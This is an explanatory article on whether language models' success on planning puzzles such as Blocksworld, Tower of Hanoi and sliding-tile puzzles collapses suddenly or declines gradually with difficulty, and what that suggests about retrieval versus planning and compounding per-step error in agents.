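# All-or-nothing and graduated success in language model reasoning, and what they show about planning

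## What does it mean for competence to be binary or graduated?

Competence at a kind of problem is binary if a solver either succeeds completely or fails completely, with little in between. It is graduated if accuracy falls a little when problems get a little harder, and effort or practice recovers some of the loss. The distinction matters in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because some studies of planning puzzles found that a model solved them perfectly up to a certain size and hardly at all beyond it. People seem to get worse and better more gradually. Some observers conclude from this difference that models reproduce solutions from their training and do no planning of their own.

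### Language models and planning problems

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces the idea back to Claude Shannon, who experimented around 1950 with guessing the next letter of an English text.

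A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Developers usually get this behaviour by training a language model further on worked solutions and then rewarding it for answers that a program can check. They can also limit how many tokens of working the model writes. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that raising this limit can let the same model solve a problem it previously failed.

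In AI, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from a starting state to a goal. A program that finds plans is a planner. A plan is valid if every action is legal when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. It is optimal if no valid plan is shorter. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes planning as a convenient test of reasoning because software can check the answers and the problems range from trivial to extremely hard. On the paper's 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, eleven more than the best conventional planner. Models can therefore produce valid plans, and the dispute is about how they do so.

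Blocksworld is the most common puzzle in this research. In it, a gripper rearranges blocks on a table. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) lists the gripper's four actions: pick up a block from the table, put the held block down on the table, stack the held block on another, and unstack a block from another. The gripper holds one block at a time and can grasp a block only if nothing is on top of it. Each block can have at most one other block directly on top of it.

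Suppose that C sits on A, with B beside them on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The problem is small, but pursuing either goal without considering the other gets in the way of the other. Someone who starts with "A on B" moves C off A and puts A on B, but then can't move B because A is on top of it. Someone who starts with "B on C" can do that immediately, but this leaves A at the bottom of the tower. Recovering from the first mistake (putting A back down, then B on C, then A on B) brings the plan to ten actions, which is valid but not optimal.

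A person doing this sees towers, while a language model usually gets a list of statements such as "C is on A". In the experiments in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), the list is in scrambled order, so the model has to work out which blocks form each tower before it can start planning.

The Tower of Hanoi is one of two other puzzles that recur. The solver moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and eight need 255.

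A sliding-tile puzzle is a square tray of numbered tiles with one empty cell. The solver has to put the numbers in order by sliding neighbouring tiles into the empty cell. The usual sizes are eight tiles in a 3-by-3 tray and fifteen in a 4-by-4 tray.

### Four things that can be binary

"Binary" can describe how success changes with difficulty, how good a single answer is, how results vary across repeated attempts at one problem, or how a solver improves with practice.

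Competence is usually called binary or graduated according to how success changes with difficulty. Researchers plot the share of problems solved against a measure of how hard they are. A solver that gets every puzzle right up to 10 moves and none from 11 moves on has a binary success curve. One that solves 90% of puzzles at 5 moves, 70% at 10, 50% at 15 and 30% at 20 has a graduated curve. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), which tests models on planning tasks in a grid world, found that success fell steadily with the length of the required plan for all but one model. It reports that success drops to 50% at roughly 30 actions for Kimi-K2.5, 23 to 25 for the Claude models and 9 for GPT-5.4. These lengths don't show how steeply each model's success falls, because a sudden drop and a gradual one can cross 50% at the same length.

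Whether success seems to collapse or decline gradually also depends on how difficulty is measured. In 2025, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, emphasized that a Claude model solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. This looks like a sudden collapse when difficulty is measured in discs, but adding one disc roughly doubles the number of moves required.

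The quality of a solver's individual answers can also be binary or graduated. A binary solver might return either the six-action plan above or gibberish, while a graduated one might sometimes return the six-action plan, sometimes the ten-action detour, and sometimes a plan that gets B onto C and stops there. Pass-or-fail marking would miss some of these differences. Partial credit, a score for the correct part of a partly correct answer, would distinguish the unfinished plan from gibberish, and a measure of economy would distinguish the detour from the six-action plan. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, measure economy as the length of the shortest plan divided by the length of the model's plan, so the six-action plan scores 1 and the detour 0.6. They also report that, of 960 sliding-puzzle plans from Claude Haiku 4.5, 538 reached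 the goal, 389 used only legal moves but ended somewhere else, and 33 contained an illegal move.

Sometimes a model's answers are either perfect or useless. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles in which the solver matches expressions in an unfamiliar language with their translations. It found an all-or-nothing pattern in both models, which human contestants also showed.

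Competence can also be binary or graduated across repeated attempts at the same puzzle, because the choice of each token usually involves some chance and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model attempts each of ten puzzles ten times and succeeds in 50 of the 100 attempts. If it always solves five of the puzzles and never solves the other five, it is binary under repetition. If it solves every puzzle in five of its ten attempts, it is graduated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave ten models text and image versions of three cognitive tests, and even the strongest models were inconsistent from run to run on the image versions.

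Competence can also develop suddenly or gradually with practice. A learner who scores 10%, 10%, 10% and 95% over four blocks of trials has suddenly understood the task, while one who scores 20%, 40%, 55% and 70% is improving gradually. For a language model, practice can mean examples and feedback within one conversation, which do not alter the network, or further training by the developer, which does. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with human participants block by block and found that their progress differed. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored above the human average while learning, but their scores dropped sharply in the test.

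A solver's success rate can decline gradually as puzzles get longer, even if it either always or never solves each individual puzzle. Suppose that a solver repeatedly attempts ten puzzles at each of three lengths. It always solves nine of the 10-move puzzles, five of the 20-move puzzles and one of the 30-move puzzles, and it never solves the others. Its success rate falls from 90% to 50% to 10%.

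In Cheng and Ling's results, three models (Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5) completed every sliding puzzle at every length tested, so pass-or-fail marking shows no decline, but their plans became less economical. Astra's economy score fell from 0.82 on puzzles with a shortest solution of 30 moves to 0.63 on those with a shortest solution of 40, for which its plans took about 63 moves. Bohnet and colleagues found nearly the reverse with Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. In their hardest series, its plans were either optimal or failed, but it succeeded intermittently before it failed every time.

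### Retrieval, procedure execution and search

One way a model can produce a valid plan is retrieval, which means producing an answer, or a template for one, that training stored in the network. The three-block problem above has been a stock example in AI since the 1970s, so a language model's training text may well contain its solution, and the model could reproduce it with the letters changed. Critics often speak of "approximate retrieval", which the commentary *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* lists as one way a system might solve problems without abstract reasoning.

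Procedure execution means carrying out a known method step by step on a new instance. Blocksworld has a simple one: put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues often found this method in Gemini's reasoning traces. It solves any ordinary Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, but it can waste actions. If B is already on C and only A still has to go on top, the method takes six actions when two would be enough. A model can also track the blocks more or less closely as it follows a procedure. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish "simulation", which keeps track of what is true after each action, from "scripting", which sets out a fixed sequence such as "unstack all".

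Search means considering alternative actions and their consequences before choosing one. In the three-block problem, there are two legal first actions: unstacking C or picking up B. A searcher looks a few steps ahead from each, notices that putting B on C buries A, and rejects that option. The idea is older than computer planning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads where they can try things out.

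On the three-block problem, all of these routes can produce the same six actions, so the plan alone is not enough to tell which route produced it. The routes can also be combined. Training can store a procedure as well as an answer, and a solver might search for its opening moves and then follow a routine. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks, trained on a form of addition, that contained both a general method and memorised answers, and the memorised answers interfered with the general method.

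People disagree about whether models "plan" partly because they disagree about which of these activities counts as planning. Some reserve the word for search, while others would also count the intelligent use of a procedure. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) instead contrasts planning with improvising. It defines a model as planning if the model internally encodes something it will write later and that encoding influences what it writes before then.

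### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. Noam Chomsky brought this distinction into linguistics in 1965. Fluent speakers know the grammar of their language, yet they misspeak and lose track of long sentences. The paper recounts how psychologists applied the distinction to infants. Babies drop their toys as though they had no notion of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they have some knowledge that their poor motor control hides. Removing such an obstacle does not always reveal competence. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract cannot produce English, but he never acquired the syntax.

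Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word "knowledge", which is awkward to apply to a computer program, and distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes an exam by cheating or fails one through anxiety despite having mastered the material. On this account, a reasoning model given too few tokens is like a student doing long multiplication without pen and paper. Millière is more cautious about the parallel, because human lapses often have temporary causes that an experimenter can remove. He thinks the nearest equivalent in a model may be two internal mechanisms that compete for control of the output.

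All four senses of "binary" describe performance, because each refers to how answers are counted or graded. Researchers can't observe competence directly, so they infer it from patterns in performance, sometimes with the help of measurements inside the network.

### From binary success to retrieval

One such inference starts from a comparison with people. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) tested models on the board game Concept, in which players guess an idea from a few clues. When models and people both got the answer, models needed fewer guesses, but otherwise they often stuck to a wrong line that people would have revised. Planning puzzles seem to show a similar contrast. People solve many of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones, improve with time and practice, and produce flawed plans that are still partly right, whereas models return either a perfect plan or a worthless one. The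 argument is that an ability to work out plans should weaken gradually as problems grow, while a stored solution is either there or missing. The conclusion is that language models retrieve plans rather than make them. The essay *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* describes a wider family of such arguments, which move from a model's failure in some simple setting to the conclusion that its successes elsewhere came from memorised examples or rules of thumb.

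## As planning problems get harder, do models fail suddenly or by degrees?

Blocksworld results from Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind and sliding-puzzle results from Cheng and Ling suggest opposite answers. As problems got harder, Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans went from optimal to failed, while the strongest models' sliding-puzzle plans kept working but became more wasteful. The argument that all-or-nothing success is a sign of retrieval relies on results like Gemini's, so it matters how reliable those results are and why the sliding puzzles came out differently.

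### Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld

Each prompt gave Gemini the rules, one small problem with its optimal plan, and a new problem to solve. A checking program then ran Gemini's plan to see whether it was valid. Bohnet and colleagues built four sets of problems:

- **High Towers** has 12 towers and a single goal block buried in one of them. The towers grow from about 8 blocks to almost 1,000.
- **Harvest** keeps the towers at 5 to 8 blocks and increases their number from 4 to 207. Each tower contributes one block to a new goal tower.
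- **Interleaved Harvest** takes two blocks from each tower, one of which lies above the other, and goes up to 100 towers.
- **Grand Challenge** increases everything together, from 6 short towers with two goal blocks to 98 towers of more than 50 blocks with 21 goal blocks.

Except in Interleaved Harvest, no two goal blocks start in the same tower, so simple counting gives the length of the shortest plan. Every block on top of a goal block has to go to the table, which takes two actions. One goal block stays where it is, as the base of the new tower, and each of the others takes two actions to put in place. If there are *k* goal blocks, with *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ blocks on top of them, the optimal cost is

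C = 2(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) + 2(*k* − 1).

The smallest Grand Challenge problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan takes 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × (2 − 1) = 22 actions, the same number as Gemini's plan.

Gemini solved the 15 easiest Grand Challenge problems, all optimally. It failed the sixteenth, solved the seventeenth with a plan of 536 actions, and failed the remaining 16. Bohnet and colleagues describe this as "a binary shift from perfect optimality to complete failure". Some failures were complete. For example, Gemini returned a plan of only 16 actions for a Harvest problem that needs 1,614.

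For comparison, two conventional planners ran with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. LAMA looks for any valid plan and accepts a long one if that saves time. The other planner uses A*, a search method that guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes. It finished only once, according to the appendix tables, with a five-action plan in High Towers. LAMA solved more problems, but its plans became longer than necessary before it began to fail. With 14 towers in Harvest, it used 94 actions, while Gemini solved the problem in 70.

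| Problem set | Problems | Solved by LAMA | Valid plans from Gemini | Optimal plans from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| High Towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

The comparison somewhat overstates Gemini's ability. The planners had only a minute, and they are general-purpose programs that search through combinations of actions. Most of these problems can be solved by a short routine: find what is on top of each goal block, clear it away, and build. A program written for that routine would solve all of those almost instantly. The planners' failures therefore show that the problems are large, not that good plans for them are hard to find.

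Gemini also received the problems in obfuscated form, with new names and wording but the same structure. The blocks became nodes in a graph, the table became a "root node", the gripper became a "transfer node", and the four Blocksworld actions became operations that attach and detach nodes. Gemini solved 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems in this form, compared with 16 in the blocks version. When the problems are split into thirds by the length of their shortest plan, from shortest to longest, Gemini solved 11, 5 and 0 in the blocks version and 7, 3 and 4 in the graph version. In the graph version it failed the smallest problem, which takes 22 actions, and solved the largest, which takes 1,284. The same model's success curve was therefore nearly binary with one wording of the problems and declined slowly and unevenly with another.

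On problems that Gemini solved, its reasoning grew steadily with the length of the optimal plan, at about 47 tokens per step, or some 23,500 tokens for a plan of 500 actions. The failures cluster at the highest token counts. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model works through the plan one step at a time and eventually runs out of room to continue, which is one of several possible explanations for an abrupt failure.

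### Intermittent failures and wasteful plans

The phrase "binary shift" fits the Grand Challenge much better than the study as a whole. Even in High Towers, where every valid plan was optimal, success did not stop at one height. Gemini solved the first eight problems, five of the next eight (which need between 301 and 619 actions), and none after that. The longest problem it solved is about twice as long as the first one it failed. Bohnet and colleagues call such a stretch a "zone of instability". Their tables give one plan per problem, so we can't tell whether Gemini would have solved each problem in this stretch only on some attempts, or whether some of the problems were reliably easier for it.

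The failed plans also differ in how close they come to the optimal length. Of the 20 listed in the High Towers table, ten have the optimal number of actions and three are two actions short. Others are fragments, such as a 55-action plan for a problem that needs 1,321. A plan of the right length could be wrong throughout or invalid only because of one misnamed block, and the checking program gives both the same mark.

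The two Harvest sets also contain plans of middling quality, which a binary shift should rule out. Five of Gemini's 14 valid plans in the standard set were longer than necessary. One was only two actions too long, but another took 456 actions where 268 would have been enough. For the graph version, the table lists nine valid but suboptimal plans, seven of them exactly two actions too long. This conflicts with the main text, where Bohnet and colleagues write that the graph plans were strictly optimal.

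The text and the tables also give different success rates for Gemini. According to the text, it solved about 58% of the problems in both Harvest sets, with 21% solved optimally in the standard set and 10% in the interleaved one. The tables match the optimal shares (9 of 43 and 5 of 50) but show valid plans for only 14 of 43 and 18 of 50 problems, or 33% and 36%. The main point holds with either set of figures, because a substantial share of the valid plans were not optimal.

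Plans for Interleaved Harvest had the most unnecessary actions. The shortest plan there moves the upper goal block of each tower straight onto the goal tower. Putting it on the table first adds two actions, and clearing more blocks than necessary adds others. Gemini found the shortest plan for two, four and six towers. With eight towers its plan was 31% too long, and from then on its valid plans were mostly 25–35% too long, though it found the shortest plan at 28 and 72 towers. LAMA found the shortest plan at eight and ten towers but did much worse than Gemini from twelve on. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that Gemini falls back on a less efficient routine when the towers can no longer be solved independently.

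### Longer sliding puzzles, more wasted moves

Cheng and Ling used 4-by-4 sliding puzzles, some with up to three cells that the empty space could not enter. Their main set has 320 boards, 80 each with shortest solutions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 moves. Each model attempted each board three times. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, and the model had to write the whole plan in one response, without tools or feedback.

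A model's score is the product of three quantities, R × Q × E. Execution reliability, R, is the share of plans with no illegal moves. Coordination, Q, is the share of those legal plans that end at the goal. Economy, E, is the shortest possible length divided by the actual length, averaged over the plans that reach the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote 927 legal plans in 960 attempts, so its R is 0.966. Of these, 538 reached the goal, so its Q is 0.580. Those 538 plans had an average economy of 0.615, which gives a score of 0.344. Averaging economy over all 960 attempts, with every failure counted as zero, gives the same number, so a model can't improve its score by succeeding only on easy boards.

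| Model | R (legal) | Q (reached goal, if legal) | E (economy, if completed) | R × Q × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 0.377 |
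| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 |

The top three models decline only in economy. Astra's overall average implies an economy of about 0.94 across the 10-move and 20-move boards, and its economy then falls to 0.82 at 30 moves and 0.63 at 40. Claude Opus 5.5 goes from about 0.86 to 0.73 and then 0.54, and Claude Fable 5 lies between the two. On a separate set of boards with shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves, all three models again completed every plan, with economies of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.37. Length may not be the only reason for these lower figures, because those boards all have two or three blocked cells. Astra wasted roughly 7 moves at length 30, 23 at length 40 and 71 on the longest boards, which is a steep increase but one that comes by degrees. Only 27% of Astra's plans in the main set were optimal. The other 73% were valid but suboptimal, a kind of plan that Gemini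 hardly ever produced in the Grand Challenge.

As solutions lengthened from 10 to 40 moves, all four models' legal plans reached the goal less often, and the weaker models declined most. The share fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 93% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 85% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 80% to 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The economy of Sol's and Sonnet's plans also halved, from around 0.7 to 0.35. On the longest boards, Sol and Sonnet still completed about two thirds of their plans, while Luna and Haiku completed about a tenth.

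When they succeeded, Luna and Haiku wrote more efficient plans than Sol and Sonnet. This is partly because they succeeded mostly on shorter boards, which are easier to solve efficiently. Board length can't be the full explanation, because Cheng and Ling found the same ordering at every length in the main set. A comparison of only completed plans would have ranked the two weakest models above the two in the middle.

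To be certain of the shortest solution, Cheng and Ling kept only boards that a solver can finish with every move bringing some tile closer to its place. The results therefore don't cover the many sliding puzzles that require moving a tile away from its place for a while. The study also didn't reach a length at which Astra, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 failed, so their completion rates might fall either gradually or suddenly beyond 60 moves.

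Models did much worse on this type of puzzle in an earlier study. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 of the smaller 3-by-3 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking had the best first-attempt result, solving 30% when given worked examples of a simple search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in its best condition. Success did not fall steadily as solutions got longer. Under one prompt, GPT-5-mini solved none of the 20 easiest puzzles but one of the ten in the middle group. Schepanowski and Ling take this to suggest that difficulty alone does not determine success, but one solved puzzle in ten is weak evidence.

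Schepanowski and Ling also let GPT-5-Thinking resume from its last legal position up to three times, told it what had gone wrong and gave it the length of the shortest solution. It solved 68% of the puzzles under these conditions. Its successful runs averaged 49 moves, against an optimum of 21, so here too many solutions were valid but much longer than necessary. In a last experiment, a program listed the legal moves and the model chose one at a time. No model solved a single puzzle this way, and most attempts ended because the model returned to a position it had already visited. Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a planning deficit. The set-up may have contributed, since each request included only the current board, the legal moves and the model's last move, so the model could not see which positions it had visited or what it had intended to do next.

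### Does the obvious plan leave room for a mediocre one?

The Blocksworld and sliding-puzzle results may differ because of the puzzles. In High Towers, Harvest and the Grand Challenge, the obvious method is to clear whatever lies on the goal blocks and then build the tower. This method always gives an optimal plan if carried out correctly, so there is little to decide. The hard part is keeping track of which block lies on which, over hundreds of actions and from a scrambled list, and a mistake there usually makes the plan illegal. A solver that uses this method will produce optimal plans and failures with almost nothing in between, whether it learned the method by rote or worked it out on the spot.

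A sliding puzzle also requires the solver to keep track of the board, but no comparably simple method gives the shortest solution. People often complete the top row first and then the next one, which works reliably but wastes moves. A model that tracks the board perfectly can still choose a poor route and produce a plan that solves the puzzle in too many moves. On this reading, the three strongest models in Cheng and Ling's study never lost track of the board, but their choice of route got worse.

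The results on Interleaved Harvest support this explanation. The model and the actions are the same as in the other Blocksworld sets, and the main difference is that clearing and then building is no longer the most efficient approach. Thirteen of Gemini's 18 valid plans there were wasteful, compared with none of the 29 in High Towers and the Grand Challenge.

In the grid-world tasks of *LLM-BabyBench*, a model has to write a sequence of turns and steps that takes an agent to a red ball without bumping into other objects. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 99.6% of the time on 8-by-8 grids and 60.8% of the time on 32-by-32 grids, yet the economy of its successful plans stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. The researchers had expected a solver that does a fixed amount of search to find less economical routes as the grids grew. The written working of the two Claude models suggests why this did not happen. They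 propose an L-shaped route with one turn, check the list of objects for anything in the way, shift the route by a row or column if something is, and settle on the first route that looks clear. The plan fails if that route is actually blocked, but otherwise it is close to the shortest possible. Opus 4.6 solved 99% of the problems that require a detour of at most three actions and 5% of those that require 17 or more.

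The researchers base this account of the L-shaped routes on one response they read in full and others they checked with a model's help. They also note that many of the strong models' successes on large grids were on problems that no near-direct route solves. Still, the account describes a solver that does a limited kind of search, considering alternatives and rejecting some of them, yet gives answers that are either near-optimal or invalid.

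The explanation does not account for everything. In standard Harvest the obvious method is optimal, and Gemini still wrote a few plans that were 19% to 70% too long. Blocksworld also allows mediocre plans. In the 50-block problem described earlier, a solver could put every block on the table before building anything, which would take 90 actions where 22 are enough. Gemini did not do this, so it was at least identifying which blocks mattered. A simpler explanation may be that the models differ, since Bohnet and colleagues tested only Gemini 3 Pro, and Cheng and Ling tested no Gemini model. Giving the same models both puzzles, with versions of Blocksworld that leave more or less room for wasted actions, would be a better test than comparing the two studies.

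### How steep are the success curves?

Economy is only part of the picture, since the usual claim is about how quickly the share of solved problems falls. *LLM-BabyBench* describes success as collapsing beyond a certain plan length. Its figures for single attempts look more like a slope:

| Model | Up to 10 actions | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 | 31 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 88% | 72% | 60% | 36% |
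| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 77% | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 20% | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39% | 8% | 3% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick lose most of their success between the first two columns, while the other three decline over the whole range. Every model with a setting for longer reasoning used the default, so these curves may understate what those models can do.

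A gradual decline like this can hide sharper contrasts between problems. Longer plans more often require a large detour, and Opus 4.6 nearly always solved problems with small detours and nearly always failed those with the largest. Its success rate therefore falls with length partly because fewer of the longer problems suit its method. Opus 4.6 was also fairly consistent across repeated attempts. Each model tried each problem three times, and Opus 4.6 either succeeded every time or failed every time on 81% of the problems, compared with only 57% for Kimi-K2.5. Whether Kimi-K2.5 solved a given problem thus depended much more on chance, although the two models' overall success rates were nearly the same.

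The clearest reports of sudden failure concern somewhat older models. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find a path between two points in a network, given its one-way links in scrambled order. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of outward search needed to tell which first step is right. Suppose point 5 links to points 3 and 4, point 3 links to point 6, and point 4 links to point 1. To get from 5 to 6, a solver has to look two links ahead to know that 3 is the right first step, so the lookahead is 2.

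On an existing benchmark with an average lookahead below 2, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%. On new problems with lookaheads up to 800, every model's accuracy fell abruptly towards zero. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, or earlier if there were many first steps to choose from. The researchers generated only ten problems for each combination of lookahead and number of choices, so each accuracy figure is fairly rough. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limit and tended to write less on the hardest problems, so running out of tokens did not cause the drop. They also failed on long chains with no choices, where they only had to find the next link in the list. All the models were nearly perfect when the links were listed in the order of travel.

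Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned the same networks into sets of statements such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy fell much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, but not always to zero. It levelled off at about a half with two possible next steps and about a quarter with four, as expected from guessing. A reader who saw only the later part of such a curve might mistake guessing for a partial ability to solve hard problems.

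Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report a "difficulty cliff" in *REASONING GYM*, a collection of over 100 generators of reasoning problems. Between the easy and hard settings, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 72 percentage points on code problems, 34 on graphs and 26 on algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 62, 30 and 28. They suggest that the models may be applying solution templates. But results from only two settings can't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or steadily between them.

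Accuracy can also decline gradually and then collapse, as it did for reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the study at the centre of the Tower of Hanoi dispute. The point of collapse differed from model to model. The answer format can also change the shape of the decline. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested eight models on spatial puzzles at five levels of difficulty. When the models had to write the whole solution at once in a strict format, the accuracy of some dropped sharply between levels, and was occasionally lower on an easier level than on a harder one. When they made one move at a time, their accuracy fell more smoothly, though it was still near zero at the hardest level.

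## How much of a sudden failure comes from scoring long answers as a whole?

One wrong move fails a plan, so a solver whose skill stays constant will fail more often as plans get longer. Under some conditions, its success rate will appear to drop suddenly.

### A small error rate over a long answer

Per-step reliability, *p*, is the probability that a single step of a long answer is correct. If *p* is the same for every step and one mistake does not make another more likely, a two-step answer is entirely correct with probability *p* × *p*, and an *n*-step answer with probability *p*ⁿ.

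Take a solver that gets 99.9% of its moves right in the Tower of Hanoi and never recovers from a mistake. With 2ᴺ − 1 moves for *N* discs, its success rates are:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

The solver is as reliable on each move with 12 discs as with 7. Its chance of solving the whole puzzle halves with every ln 2 ÷ (−ln *p*) additional moves, or roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 693 moves here. If it made a tenth as many mistakes per move, the decline would have the same shape but start about three discs later.

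This kind of decline can't be arbitrarily steep, because whatever the value of *p*, the answer must become about 22 times as long for success to fall from 90% to 10%. The decline looks abrupt in the Tower of Hanoi, where that takes only four or five extra discs, but it would look gradual in a puzzle where each increase in size adds only a few moves.

Gemini 3 Pro's success rate on the High Towers set of Blocksworld problems falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. It solved five of the eight problems that took 301 to 619 actions. At the same error rate, it would still solve about one in four problems at 1,321 actions, but it solved none of the 32 longer problems. All-or-nothing marking therefore can't fully explain the drop.

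The formula also suits some problems better than others. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a collection of mathematical programming problems, but notes that many of them depend on finding one good simplification rather than on a long chain of error-free steps.

### The half-life of an AI agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and estimated how long each task takes a person. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it has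 a 50% chance of success. It has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

If an agent has a constant failure rate throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. People's success declined more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would complete about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also points out that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

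Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. A shape value of 1 means constant risk, and lower values mean that the risk falls. The strongest models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had a value of 0.37. In light of this, Ord gave up the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), although Hamilton's curve fits no better than METR's.

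*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the data do not support a falling risk either. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 minutes on the other half. It then completes 72% of 10-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to that result would predict 26% for 40-minute tasks, but the agent completes 41%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The risk appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

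Zhao's solution is to run the agent on each task more than once. If the risk within each task is constant, two runs of a 10-minute task both succeed as often as one run of a 20-minute task, which is 56% of the time in the example. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs both succeed more often than the one long run does. None of the main analyses of METR's data showed a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising risk. Results from the second release were mixed, because the sign of a rising risk disappeared when Zhao left out tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. These comparisons assume that repeated runs are independent. Even a clear result could mean either that errors compound or that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest.

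Experiments that set the number of steps directly are easier to interpret. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them older or small, on four kinds of task at several lengths. The *p*ⁿ curve, which assumes a constant success rate *p* per step, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, models were nearly perfect up to some length and then failed. However, *p* was not constant, since average accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One task was to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. At a constant success rate per link, it would then have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

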